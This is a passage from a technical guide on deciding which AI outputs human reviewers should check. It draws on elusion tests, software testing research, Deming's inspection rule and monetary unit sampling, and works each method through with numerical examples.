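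Their remedy is to discard a larger share of the records from areas that officers visit more. If 90% of visits go to one area, an analyst drops 90% of the crimes that officers find there and 10% of those they find in the other. Applied to the review log, this leaves about 5 of the 54 errors on hard-looking outputs and about 5 of the 6 on easy-looking ones, which correctly suggests equal error rates. Weighting each error in inverse proportion to how often the team checked its group has the same effect and wastes less data. With the remedy, each area's share of simulated patrols settled near its true share of crime, but the method still requires some visits to both areas.

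### The elusion test

A team that already targets its checks can find out what it is missing without running the whole pilot by borrowing the *elusion test* from legal document review. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents from a collection of millions. A keyword search or a trained model selects the documents that people will read and sets the rest aside. The elusion test draws a random sample from the documents set aside to estimate the *elusion rate*, which is the share of them that are relevant.

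Lawyers need such a test because searchers are poor judges of what they have missed. Grossman and Cormack recount a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average, they had found 20%. About 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, and Grossman and Cormack note that people often take such a high rate to mean that little is missing. A reviewer who keeps finding errors in hard-looking outputs could likewise wrongly assume that few errors remain elsewhere.

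For AI outputs, the set-aside pile would be the 8,000 easy-looking outputs. Suppose a team normally checks only hard-looking outputs, but in one month it has time for 400 extra reviews and draws them at random from this pile. If it finds 4 errors, the elusion rate is 4 ÷ 400 = 1%, and the pile contains an estimated 8,000 × 1% = 80 errors, with a 95% interval of roughly 20 to 200. The pilot's 400 easy-looking outputs serve the same purpose, so a team that has just run the pilot doesn't need a separate elusion test.

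A low elusion rate can be misleading. Grossman and Cormack point out that if 1% of a collection is relevant, a search that finds nothing has an elusion rate of 1%. The number of missed errors is more useful, especially when compared with the number found. In version C, 500 checks on hard-looking outputs would find about 5 errors, while the set-aside pile would contain 80. A sample with no errors gives only an upper bound on the error rate. Grossman and Cormack calculate that finding no relevant documents in a sample of 1,600 is consistent with a rate of up to 0.23%.

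The test also does not detect reviewers' mistakes. In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest works through an imaginary case with 5 million documents. Reviewers marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and nobody read the other 4 million. An elusion sample suggests that the unread documents include 80,000 relevant ones, so the search seems to have found 250,000 of 330,000 relevant documents, or 76%. But samples of the documents that reviewers did read show that only 225,000 of those marked relevant were relevant, and that reviewers wrongly rejected another 300,000. The true share found is 225,000 of 605,000, or 37%.

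Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a similar result in a real comparison by the law firm Redgrave. A team of 24 reviewers worked through about 45,000 documents with the help of a trained model. A sample of the set-aside documents suggested that the team had found 100% of the relevant material. When an expert reviewed a random sample of the whole collection without knowing the earlier decisions, the figure was 64%. For AI outputs, the equivalent mistake is approving a wrong output, which an elusion test will not detect unless the team also rechecks some of the outputs it has approved.

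### When to repeat the pilot

A pilot's result applies to one model, one prompt and one mix of tasks. A new model may fail on different kinds of work, and a new prompt may change which instructions the model follows, so the team should repeat the pilot after either change.

The test needs repeating when a new kind of task appears, because nobody has checked whether apparent difficulty predicts errors on it. If only the proportions of the existing kinds of task change, the team can recalculate the lift from the old error rates. In version A, suppose the number of hard-looking outputs doubles to 4,000 and the error rates stay at 4% for those outputs and 0.25% for the rest. The batch now contains 160 + 15 = 175 errors, an overall rate of 1.75%, so the lift falls from 4 to about 2.3 even though the system performs as before.

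Apparent difficulty also depends on the rater, so a new rater may sort the same tasks differently. Forrest lists reviewer turnover and revised instructions among the reasons judgements drift during a long document review. Either could make the results of two pilots differ even if the AI system has not changed.

When none of these things has changed, the team should add new results to the old ones instead of starting again. Three pilots under the same conditions would together contain about 15 errors instead of 5, enough to noticeably narrow the interval for the lift. A team that cannot devote several months' budgets to pilots can collect the same evidence more slowly by permanently checking a small random sample alongside its targeted checks.

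## Choosing checks to catch the most errors

A team that knows roughly how error rates differ between hard-looking and easy-looking outputs still has to decide how to divide its review time between them. If its only aim is to catch errors, it also needs to know how long a review takes in each group.

### Errors caught per unit of review time

Suppose that a share e of the outputs in a group are wrong and that each output takes time t to review. A reviewer who spends time T on the group checks T ÷ t outputs and on average catches

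T × e ÷ t

errors. The group's *yield* is e ÷ t, the number of errors caught per unit of review time. If one group has a higher yield than another, moving an hour of review to it from the other group always raises the expected catch. A team therefore catches the most errors by reviewing the group with the highest yield until no outputs are left there, then moving on to the group with the next highest yield.

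This rule treats all errors as equally bad and assumes reviewers recognise every error they see. If some errors would do more harm than others, expected loss replaces the error rate.

When every review takes the same time, only the error rates matter. With 500 checks, the average catches in the worked case are:

| Outputs checked | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-looking only | 20 | 10 | 5 |
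| Uniform sample | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Easy-looking only | 1.25 | 3.75 | 5 |

A team that checks only hard-looking outputs catches the number of errors a uniform sample would catch, multiplied by the lift. In version C, where the lift is 1, targeting therefore catches as many errors as uniform sampling. It would catch fewer only if hard-looking outputs were wrong less often than average, as in the tests where o3-mini made more errors on pronouns than on high-school maths.

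### When hard-looking outputs take longer to check

Review times are unlikely to be equal, since a contract with many cross-references takes longer to check than a two-line reply. Suppose a hard-looking output takes three units of time, an easy-looking one takes one, and the team has 500 units.

The team can then check about 167 hard-looking outputs or 500 easy-looking ones. A fifth of the outputs in a uniform sample look hard, so the average review takes 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 units, and the team can check about 357 outputs.

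| Outputs checked | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-looking only (167) | 6.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Uniform sample (357) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Easy-looking only (500) | 1.25 | 3.75 | 5 |

Targeting hard-looking outputs still works best in version A. In version B it does slightly worse than uniform sampling, even though hard-looking outputs have twice the average error rate. In version C it catches less than half as many errors as uniform sampling.

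The break-even point follows from the yields. Let L be the lift and e the error rate of the whole batch. Hard-looking outputs then yield L × e errors per review, and a uniform sample yields e. Dividing each by its review time shows that targeting wins if

L > review time of a hard-looking output ÷ average review time

Here the break-even lift is 3 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.1. It would be 1.7 if hard-looking outputs took twice as long to review as easy-looking ones, and 3.6 if they took ten times as long.

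Checking hard-looking outputs catches more errors per hour than checking easy-looking ones if the ratio of their error rates is greater than the ratio of their review times. In version A, hard-looking outputs are wrong 16 times as often as easy-looking ones, so they are worth targeting unless they take more than 16 times as long to check. In version B, the limit is 2.7 times as long.

A pilot of 500 reviews measures review times much more precisely than the lift, because every review provides a time but only about five find an error. In version A, the 95% interval for the lift ran from 1.4 to 5.0. That justifies targeting if all reviews take the same time, but it doesn't rule out a lift below 2.1.

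A team that doesn't know which version applies can average over them. If all three are equally likely and hard-looking outputs take three times as long to review, the team can expect to catch 3.9 errors by checking only hard-looking outputs, 3.6 with a uniform sample and 3.3 by checking only easy-looking outputs. Uniform sampling catches 0.3 fewer errors on average than checking only hard-looking outputs, but it removes the risk of catching only 1.7. If review times are equal, the team has no such reason to choose uniform sampling, because checking only hard-looking outputs catches 11.7 errors on average and at least as many as uniform sampling in every version.

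In METR's programming data, the odds of failure roughly quadruple when a task takes people five times longer. If review time also grew fivefold, reviewers would catch slightly more errors per hour on short tasks than on long ones, so the yields may be close in that kind of work. But checking a task is often quicker than doing it. If a reviewer can run a set of tests on a day-long project almost as fast as on a ten-minute fix, reviewing the long project is the better use of time.

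### Error rate and share of errors

In version B, a check on a hard-looking output is more likely to find an error than a check on an easy-looking one, so it would be a mistake to send most checks to easy-looking outputs, even though most of the errors are there. If review times are equal, 500 checks on hard-looking outputs would catch 10 errors. Dividing those checks 40:60 between hard-looking and easy-looking outputs, in proportion to the errors, would catch 200 × 2% + 300 × 0.75% = 6.25.

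The share of errors that fall in hard-looking outputs limits what targeting can achieve. A team that reviewed all 2,000 hard-looking outputs in version B would catch only 40 errors and miss the other 60. To miss fewer, it would also have to check easy-looking outputs or make the AI system produce fewer errors.

A small group can have a very high error rate and still contain few errors. Suppose the batch included 50 outputs based on badly scanned documents, and 20% of those outputs were wrong. Checking all 50 would catch 10 errors, as many as 500 checks on hard-looking outputs catch in version B. The team should start with these 50, but it would then need to look elsewhere for the rest of the errors.

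### Random testing and partition testing

Software testers have debated a similar question for decades. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) traces the disagreement to two textbooks of the late 1970s. One called random testing probably the poorest way to design tests, and the other recommended it for a program's final testing.

The alternative, *partition testing*, divides a program's possible inputs into groups, such as one per feature, and tries at least one input from each. Testers expected it to work better because it uses knowledge about the program and tests every feature.

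In 1984, Duran and Ntafos published simulations that cast doubt on the advantage of partition testing, which divides inputs into groups and tests each group. They compared one test in each of 25 groups with 25 tests drawn at random from all inputs. Each group had a 2% chance of having a failure rate above 98%. Otherwise, its failure rate was below 4.9%. When Hamlet and Taylor repeated this simulation, partition testing found at least one failure with a probability of 0.75, compared with 0.66 for random testing. Duran and Ntafos calculated that 32 random tests would do as well as the 25 partition tests. If devising the groups takes more effort than running seven extra tests, random testing is the better choice.

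Hamlet and Taylor doubted that the model was realistic, partly because its average failure rate of about 4% was high for released software. They varied the failure rates, the number of groups and the number of tests per group, but random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing.

The difference grew when they made the failure-prone groups smaller, because random tests then rarely reached those groups, while partition testing still gave each of them a test. At the extreme, partition testing found a failure with probability 0.71, compared with 0.48 for random testing. In another simulation, most groups were "hidden" from random tests and the overall failure rate was low. Partition testing was clearly better if at least one in 100 hidden groups failed on every input, but random testing was significantly better if only one in 1,000 did.

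Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing has an advantage only when it puts more tests where failures are likely. Making the inputs within each group more alike made little difference, although Duran and Ntafos had thought it important.

*Equal allocation* gives every group the same number of checks, whatever its size. In the worked case, with 250 checks on hard-looking outputs and 250 on easy-looking ones, all taking the same time, the team catches 10.6 errors in version A, 6.9 in version B and 5 in version C. Equal allocation catches more errors than uniform sampling in versions A and B because the smaller group happens to have more errors per output. If the smaller group had fewer errors per output, equal allocation would catch fewer errors than uniform sampling.

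To apply this finding, Hamlet and Taylor proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on the parts of a program most likely to fail. They suggested testing a routine more heavily if the least experienced programmer wrote it, if it had failed before, if it needed major changes after an inspection, if its design changed late, or if a designer or programmer felt uneasy about it. Unease is an impression, like apparent difficulty, but the other signs come from the project's history. A team reviewing AI outputs could likewise target tasks affected by a recent prompt change, or kinds of task that have gone wrong before, provided it corrects for how often it checked each kind.

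### What proportional sampling guarantees

*Proportional allocation* divides checks among groups in proportion to their size. In the worked case, it assigns exactly 100 checks to hard-looking outputs and 400 to easy-looking ones. A uniform sample contains these numbers only on average. Chen and colleagues review a proof that proportional allocation is the only allocation guaranteed to be at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures are.

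The guarantee follows from a short calculation. If a share e of all outputs are wrong, n random checks miss every error with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With proportional allocation, a group that contains a share w of the outputs gets n × w checks. If its error rate is eᵢ and its share is wᵢ, the probability of missing every error is

[(1 − e₁)^w₁ × (1 − e₂)^w₂ × …]ⁿ

The bracket contains a weighted geometric mean of the groups' shares of correct outputs. A geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean, which here is 1 − e, so proportional allocation is never more likely than random sampling to miss every error. The two are equally likely to do so only if all groups have the same error rate. Any non-proportional allocation samples some group at a lower rate than the batch as a whole, and all the errors might be in that group.

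The proof assumes that the groups do not overlap, that both methods use the same number of tests, and that the tester draws tests independently and with equal probability within each group. The tester may draw the same test twice, which matters little in a large batch. The number of tests for each group must also be a whole number. If it isn't, Chen and colleagues recommend giving each group one test and then repeatedly adding a test to the group with the lowest sampling rate.

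The guarantee barely helps a team trying to catch as many errors as possible. In version A, it raises the probability of finding at least one error from 99.34% to 99.38%, while the average number caught stays at 5. The benefit can be larger when there are few tests and many groups. In an experiment with errors planted in published programs, a refined form of proportional sampling was on average about 7.5% more effective than random testing. Results for individual programs ranged from no significant improvement to 27%.

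Ntafos criticised the idea that proportional sampling is the best way to do partition testing. Chen and colleagues replied that they had never claimed this. They recommend it as a cautious choice for testers who know nothing about where the failures are, and accept that another allocation may be better for testers who know something. A team whose pilot shows a lift of 4 does know something about where the failures are, so the recommendation no longer applies to it.

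### Uncertain failure rates

Most of these studies compared the two methods using specified failure rates. Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, argued that this systematically favours random testing, because testers do not know the rates beforehand. When he treated the rates as random variables, partition testing compared better. As Chen and colleagues report his result, if the groups' failure rates are independent and have the same expected value, partition testing can be up to k times as likely as random testing to find a failure, where k is the number of groups.

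As an extreme example, suppose the inputs fall into ten groups, one of which contains almost all of them. Each group independently has a 1% chance of failing on every input and otherwise never fails. Ten random tests will almost always fall in the large group, so they have only about a 1% chance of finding a failure. Testing one input from each group raises that chance to 9.6%.

Yet both methods find 0.1 failures on average. The random tests usually find none but occasionally find ten, while the partition tests rarely find more than one. For a given number of checks, the expected number of errors found depends only on each group's expected error rate, not on how uncertain that rate is. Gutjahr's argument therefore gives no reason to spread checks across groups if a team only wants to correct as many outputs as possible. The argument matters more when a team wants to discover new kinds of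 failure, since ten failures in one group may all have the same cause.

### When an error leads to a repair

A software tester who finds a failure usually repairs the program, which can prevent many later failures. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) therefore judged testing methods by how often the repaired program would fail in use. They compared *debug testing*, which looks for failures where testers expect them, with *operational testing*, which draws inputs as they would occur in normal use.

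Neither debug testing nor operational testing always produced the more reliable program. Debug testing may find more failures, but repairing them does little for reliability if they would hardly ever occur in use. Operational testing tends to find the most frequent failures first, so it can produce a more reliable program even when it finds fewer failures.

The difference can be large for AI outputs too. Suppose a single fault in the prompt causes all 60 errors on easy-looking outputs in version B, while the 40 errors on hard-looking outputs have 40 separate causes, each causing one error a month. With equal review times, 500 checks on hard-looking outputs catch 10 errors. If the team repairs all 10 causes, about 90 errors will remain next month. A uniform sample catches only 5 errors on average, 2 of them on hard-looking outputs, but it has a 95% chance of including at least one error caused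 by the faulty prompt. If the team repairs the prompt and the causes of the 2 errors on hard-looking outputs, about 38 errors will remain.

This example deliberately favours uniform sampling. If the common fault affected hard-looking outputs, targeting would find it sooner. Repairs may also cause new errors. A change to a prompt can affect any output, and Frankl and colleagues point out that even in ordinary programs a repair may break something else.

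### What carries over to AI outputs

Sorting outputs into groups catches more errors only if the team checks some groups more heavily and those groups yield more errors per check. This is the main lesson of the testing debate, and it applies to any kind of check because it follows from arithmetic.

The sizes of the differences do not carry over to a reviewer who corrects outputs one by one, because most of the studies measured the probability of finding at least one failure. One failure is enough to show that a program needs repair, but this reviewer needs to find as many errors as possible. With 500 checks, the probability of finding at least one error indicates almost nothing about how many will be found. In version A, it is over 99% both for a uniform sample, which catches 5 errors, and for checks on hard-looking outputs, which catch 20.

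A software group can also plausibly fail almost every time, because all its inputs may run through the same faulty line of code. AI errors are usually more scattered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong only 20% of the time even on division problems with prime answers, a weak area for the model.

Duran and Ntafos's point about the time needed to form groups does apply, but how much it matters depends on how the team finds hard-looking tasks. At ten seconds a task, rating all 10,000 tasks would use about 28 of the 100 available hours. That would leave time for only about 360 twelve-minute reviews, and targeting would need a lift of about 1.4 to match 500 uniform checks. The team could instead rate tasks in random order until it had enough hard-looking ones. Finding each one would take five ratings, or 50 seconds, so the break-even lift would be only about 1.07. Sorting by something a computer already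 records, such as document length, would take almost no time.

Researchers have looked for the same kind of break-even point in automated testing. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* examines how much time the analysis behind each systematic test can take before random testing becomes more efficient.

### Review rankings compared at the same budget

A recent comparison shows how much better a good ranking can be than uniform sampling. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used data in which people compared AI systems on four criteria, such as task performance and communication style, and chose an overall winner. A simple rule predicted the winner by averaging the four scores. Of its 26,710 predictions, 487 (1.8%) named the system the person had rejected.

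Pan and colleagues then calculated what share of these 487 errors a reviewer would reach with different rankings and budgets:

| Predictions reviewed first | 1% budget | 5% budget | 10% budget | 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Smallest difference in average score | 3% | 16% | 32% | 64% |
| Criteria favour different sides | 5% | 27% | 54% | 64% |
| Two criteria against one, with the fourth tied | 6% | 32% | 55% | 60% |
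| Highest risk according to a model trained on earlier errors | 13% | 43% | 60% | 76% |

The trained model's lift fell from about 13 at the smallest budget to about 4 at the largest. This follows from the yield rule, because the riskiest predictions are reviewed first and each further review is less likely to find an error. The ranking that used two-against-one cases needed no training. The 2,222 such cases made up 8.3% of the total and contained 54% of the errors. With the same review budget, the trained model did no better.

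The results also depend on what counts as an error. When Pan and colleagues also counted predictions of a winner where the person had called a tie, the number of errors rose to 2,035. The two-against-one cases contained only 24% of these errors, while the same number of cases selected by a model trained to predict this broader set contained 32%.

These rankings used people's scores for the responses themselves, which a reviewer who has seen only the task doesn't have, and the errors were disagreements about preference rather than mistakes of fact. The lifts therefore don't show how well selecting by apparent difficulty would work. The comparison also counts only the errors that reviewers would reach, not how many they would correct or how long the reviews would take. Close cases may well take longer to judge, but the two-against-one cases had a lift of 6.5, so each would have to take 6.5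 times as long as the average review before uniform sampling caught as many errors per hour.

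## Choosing checks by the cost of an error

A team may know which errors would do the most harm even when it can't tell which outputs are likely to be wrong. The expected loss from an output is its chance of being wrong multiplied by its stakes. If every output is about equally likely to be wrong, the team prevents the most loss by checking the highest-stakes outputs first.

Suppose that in the worked case an unnoticed error costs $40,000 on a high-stakes output and $200 on any other. As before, about 2 of the 200 high-stakes outputs are wrong, whichever version is true. If all reviews take the same time, 500 checks prevent these losses on average:

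| Outputs checked | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample | $4,980 | $4,980 | $4,980 |
| Hard-looking only | $19,920 | $9,960 | $4,980 |
| All 200 high-stakes, then 300 others at random | $80,600 | $80,600 | $80,600 |
| All 200 high-stakes, then 300 hard-looking | $82,400 | $81,200 | $80,600 |

A team that checks the high-stakes outputs and 300 others at random catches only 5 errors, no more than with a uniform sample. But 2 of the 5 are high-stakes, so the team prevents about 16 times as much loss as it would with a uniform sample. It can do this without knowing which version is true. In version A, checking only hard-looking outputs catches 20 errors but prevents a quarter as much loss as checking the high-stakes outputs and 300 others.

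The advantage of checking high-stakes outputs first depends on how widely the stakes vary. In version A, this beats checking only hard-looking outputs if a high-stakes error is more than about 10 times as harmful as an ordinary one. In version B, about 4 times as harmful is enough, and in version C, any difference is enough.

### When a check is worth its cost

Ranking outputs by stakes shows where to start but not where to stop. Let e be the chance that an output is wrong, D the loss if nobody notices, c the cost of a review and s the reviewer sensitivity, which is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer recognises as wrong. Without a review, the expected loss is e × D. With one, the team pays c and still loses e × (1 − s) × D on average, because the reviewer misses some errors. The review is worth its cost if

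e × s × D > c

If the error rate is 1%, a review costs $5 and the reviewer recognises every error, D must be more than $5 ÷ 0.01 = $500 for the review to be worthwhile. The cost of correcting an error reduces D. If an error would cost $600 unnoticed and $150 to correct, catching it saves only $450, which is below the $500 threshold.

In the worked case, the high-stakes outputs are far above the threshold and the others, at $200 per error, are below it. If the team has no better estimate of the error rate than 1% for every output, it should stop after 200 reviews, even though it has time for 500. Another 300 random checks would cost $1,500 and prevent only $600 in losses.

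Knowing how error rates differ would change this advice. In version A, 4% of hard-looking outputs are wrong, so their threshold is $125, and 300 checks on ordinary hard-looking outputs would prevent $2,400 in losses for the same $1,500. The threshold for easy-looking outputs rises to $2,000. If the team doesn't have time to check every output above the threshold, it should rank outputs by e × s × D ÷ c, the expected loss prevented per dollar of review.

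### Deming's all-or-none rule

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming derived the same threshold for factories and explained it in *Out of the Crisis* (1986).

A factory buys parts and builds them into assemblies. Inspecting a part costs k₁. If a defective part goes into an assembly, the factory pays k₂ to take the assembly apart, repair it and test it again. A share p of the parts are defective, and finding a good replacement costs k. The average cost per part is

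- with inspection: k₁ + p × k
- without inspection: p × (k₂ + k)

The replacement cost is the same in both cases, so inspection is cheaper if p × k₂ > k₁, that is, if p is above the break-even rate k₁ ÷ k₂.

Inspecting only some of the parts is never the cheapest option, except at the break-even rate, where every choice costs the same. If the factory inspects a random fraction f, the average cost, leaving out replacements, is

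f × k₁ + (1 − f) × p × k₂

Each additional inspection changes this cost by the same amount, so the factory should inspect every part if an inspection saves money on average, and none if it loses money.

Deming applied the rule to a television manufacturer that tested every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost 30 cents and replacing a bad circuit later cost 100 times as much, so the break-even rate was 1%, but only about 1.5 circuits in 10,000 were bad. The tests wasted almost 30 cents per circuit, or nearly $18 on a set with 60 circuits, close to 10% of the cost of making the set.

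In another example, a bank paid 25 cents to check a transaction and $500 to correct an error that surfaced later. The break-even error rate was 1 in 2,000, and at least 1 transaction in 1,000 was wrong, so the bank should check them all. Deming also warned that a checker may find only half of such errors. With s = 0.5, the break-even rate doubles to 1 in 1,000. If exactly 1 transaction in 1,000 were wrong, the checks would then save only as much as they cost.

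### Conditions for the rule

Deming assumed that a defective part always makes the assembly fail, that a good one never does, and that the factory tests every assembly before it leaves the plant. A defect therefore costs a repair. AI outputs often go straight to a customer with no final test, so D has to include whatever harm follows.

The error rate must also stay reliably on one side of the break-even rate, or the process must be in *statistical control*, producing defects at a steady rate with only random variation. In 1985, Emmanuel Papadakis stressed that the rule depends on continuous monitoring to confirm that one of these conditions holds. In his manufacturing examples, inspecting everything saved money where the rule called for it. Deming hoped that factories would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting, but several of the factories Papadakis described had no prospect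 of doing so. A company may likewise have to keep checking all its high-stakes AI outputs indefinitely.

Reviewers can decide separately for each kind of output whether to check all or none. For products with many parts, Deming's book gives each kind of part its own break-even rate, so the factory inspects every part of some kinds and none of others. In the worked case, this means checking all 200 high-stakes outputs and none of the other 9,800.

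### Objections to the rule

The rule assumes the error rate is known. If the rate varies unpredictably between batches, a sample can show which batches need full inspection. *Separated Effects of a Cost Function and a Prior Distribution* (Satō, 1977) discusses Bayesian plans, which combine the costs with a prior distribution to find the sample with the lowest expected total cost. The prior distribution is the set of probabilities the inspector assigns to different defect rates before sampling. It is difficult to specify, and a team with a new AI system has little basis for doing so.

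Deming accepted that quality can be this erratic and recommended rules that Joyce Orsini had worked out in her doctoral thesis. The factory inspects everything if a missed defect costs at least 1,000 times as much as an inspection, and it inspects nothing if a missed defect costs less than 10 times as much. For ratios in between, it tests 200 items and inspects the rest only if it finds a defect. With an error rate of 1%, a sample of 200 outputs would contain at least one error about 87% of the time, so the reviewer in the worked case would usually have to check the other 9,800 with only 300 reviews left.

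The proof also assumes that checking one output gives no information about the others. If errors occur in groups, finding one is a reason to check neighbouring outputs, and a partial check can be worth more than the formula implies.

The cost of an error that reaches a customer is also hard to determine. Deming thought the business lost through a dissatisfied customer could be enormous and was impossible to estimate. This uncertainty matters less when the costs are far apart, as in the bank's case, where they were 25 cents and $500.

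Finally, the calculation is based on current conditions, which can change. Deming (1971), in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, described a company where the best workload was only 60 items per inspector per day, so low that the company would have struggled to find enough inspectors or room for them. After better supervision and changes to the physical conditions, the best workload tripled. A team reviewing AI summaries might display the source passage beside each claim. If that cut the cost of a review from $5 to $2, the threshold at a 1% error rate would fall from $500 to $200.

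### Sampling to learn the error rate

If the error rate is steady and known, a random sample contains no information about the outputs outside it. For example, if a team knows that each output independently has a 1% chance of being wrong and samples 500 of 10,000 outputs, it should expect 95 errors among the other 9,500 whether it finds no errors in the sample or ten. Deming concluded that using such a sample to decide whether to inspect the rest is no better than tossing a coin and costs more.

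In practice the team doesn't know the error rate and has to estimate it from a sample. The threshold depends heavily on this rate. If it were 0.1% instead of 1%, a $5 review would be worth its cost only for outputs with stakes above $5,000. Deming therefore insisted that "no inspection" must not mean no information. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) likewise advises factories to inspect enough to know that the supplier's process is still in control.

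*On Probability As a Basis For Action* (Deming, 1975) distinguishes studies that estimate how many items in a batch belong to some class from studies that guide changes to the process to improve future products. Reviewing a uniform sample removes few of this month's errors. Its main value is what the team learns about the error rate and its causes, which can guide both next month's reviews and repairs to the system.

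### Monetary unit sampling

Checking only the outputs with the highest stakes provides no such information about the rest. Auditors can get it with monetary unit sampling, which draws individual units of money and so gives even small amounts some chance of selection. That chance is proportional to value. A $40 transaction contains 40 sampling units, as Dummies' *How Does Monetary Unit Sampling Work* explains. The method is still in use, and the US Government Accountability Office revised its example documentation for it in the *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2026).

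For AI outputs, the stakes take the place of the invoice amounts. In the worked case they add up to 200 × $40,000 + 9,800 × $200, or about $10 million. Suppose the team can tolerate a loss of $200,000, which is 2% of the total, and expects to find no errors. The number of checks for 95% confidence is

n = 3 × total stakes ÷ tolerable loss = 3 × 10,000,000 ÷ 200,000 = 150

The factor 3 comes from the 95% confidence level. If wrong outputs accounted for 2% of the dollars, the chance that a random sample of 150 dollars would include none from a wrong output would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or just under 5%. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces an auditing table, also gives an upper limit of 2.0% for a sample of 150 with nothing wrong.

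The team lists the outputs with a running total of their stakes. It divides $10 million by 150 to get an interval of about $66,700, picks a random dollar within the first interval, and takes every 66,700th dollar after it. It reviews the outputs that contain those dollars. A $40,000 output has a 60% chance of selection and a $200 output about 0.3%, so the 150 checks cover about 120 high-stakes outputs and 30 others. A uniform sample of 150 would contain about 3 high-stakes outputs.

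If all 150 outputs are right, the team can be 95% confident that the month's errors will cost less than $200,000, provided its estimates of the stakes are correct. This limit applies to the total cost of the errors, so the month could still include thousands of errors costing a few dollars each.

Expecting no errors is unrealistic in the worked case. If 1% of outputs are wrong, the true loss is about $100,000, half the tolerable amount, but 150 checks would still find at least one error 78% of the time. Auditors who expect some errors take a larger sample. The example in HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling tutorial*, a guide to audit software, has a tolerable misstatement of 3% and an expected misstatement of 1%, and requires 219 checks. About 100 would be enough if no errors were expected.

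With 150 checks, monetary unit sampling would prevent about $48,000 in losses, compared with $60,000 if all the checks went to high-stakes outputs. However, it also gives the team an upper limit on the loss across the whole batch.

### Fixable errors and severe errors

Stakes and likelihood may still not be enough to decide which outputs to review, because some errors are harder to correct than others. Park and colleagues, whose 720-answer test appeared in the discussion of the purposes of review, proposed a score that includes this:

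review value = risk × affordance × impact ÷ review cost

*Risk* is how likely an answer seems to be wrong. *Affordance* rates, from 0 to 1, how far the evidence allows a clear correction. It is the product of two ratings, one for whether the evidence shows what needs correcting and one for whether there is one obvious way to correct it. *Impact* rates how serious the error would be. Park and colleagues set the review cost to 1 for every answer.

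They built the test from questions about financial tables and scientific claims, inserted errors of five types, and chose the affordance and impact of each type by hand. The last column shows the share of each type that the review-value ranking left unreviewed in one run, with a budget of 144 reviews, or 20% of the answers:

| Type of error | Affordance | Impact | Left unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
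| Altered number | 1.00 | 1 | 7% |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 50% |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 78% |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 63% |
| Overstated scope | 0.09 | 2 | 100% |

Ranking by risk alone left 60.5% of all errors unreviewed. Ranking by review value left 60.0%, the minimum possible with 144 reviews for 360 errors. The review-value ranking also sent more correctable errors to review, so 72% of all errors remained after correction, compared with 88% under the risk ranking.

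But when Park and colleagues weighted each unreviewed error by its impact, the review-value ranking did worse than risk alone, leaving 67% of the weighted total unreviewed compared with 55%. In this test the most serious errors were hard to correct, so the review-value ranking, which favours easy corrections, put many of them lower down.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on what reviewers can do about an error they can't correct. The study gives no credit for withholding an answer or passing it to a specialist. If a reviewer notices a wrong dose in a discharge letter, holding the letter back prevents the harm even if the reviewer doesn't know the right dose. For high-stakes outputs like this, reviewers' ability to correct an error should count for little in choosing what to check.

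The 50% error rate also makes the test unlike ordinary work. With 360 errors and 144 reviews, a good ranking can use every review on an error, so the remaining choice is which errors to correct. In the worked case, there are only 100 errors for 500 reviews, and the hard part is finding them. Park and colleagues repeated the test with error rates as low as 5%. At that rate, both rankings left about 16% of errors unreviewed, but the share left uncorrected was 63% with the risk ranking and 55% with the review-value ranking. The review-value ranking's advantage also depends on the hand-set ratings, and it disappeared when the researchers raised the two ratings behind affordance by 0.2.

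### Stakes and severity

Park and colleagues' impact score depends on the type of error, so a wrong conclusion scores 3 whether the answer is for a newsletter or a safety report. The score measures *severity*, the seriousness of a particular error, which a reviewer can judge only after finding it. Stakes depend on how the output will be used, and the team estimates them before anyone has checked it. A discharge letter has high stakes, but an error in it may be no worse than a misspelled street name.

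Auditors distinguish the two by measuring the *tainting* of a misstated amount, which is the misstatement as a percentage of the recorded value. An invoice recorded at $1,000 that should be $800 has a tainting of 20%. In HighBond's example of 219 checks, the auditor can consider the account materially misstated if the taintings add up to more than about 219%. Two invoices with taintings of 100% and a third with a tainting of 20% would be just enough.

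A team can use the same idea to correct its estimates of stakes, which people often make by picturing the worst possible error. Suppose reviewers record the severity of each error they find, and the average error causes a tenth of the worst-case loss. D is then a tenth of the original estimate, and a $5 review at a 1% error rate is worth its cost only for outputs with a worst-case loss above $5,000, rather than $500. Severity also helps a team decide whether to accept a batch, and inspection standards sort defects into classes for this purpose. But when a team is choosing what to check, it can only guess at severity, because nobody has found the errors yet.

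### How stakes can mislead

Rough guesses at the stakes are often good enough. If a high-stakes error really cost $4,000, a tenth of the team's estimate, checking those outputs would still be worthwhile, because the expected loss per output would be $40 and a review costs $5. Putting an output in the wrong class is more dangerous. If the batch contained another 20 high-stakes outputs that the team had classed as ordinary, they would add an expected $8,000 to the month's losses, and the team would check them only by chance. Monetary unit sampling can't select an output with estimated stakes of zero, so every output needs a minimum value above zero.

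Such misclassification is likely when an output looks trivial but affects an important decision. For example, an AI system might extract a date from a contract, which looks like a clerical task, and another program might use that date to cancel the contract. To estimate the stakes, the team has to find out how the output will be used.

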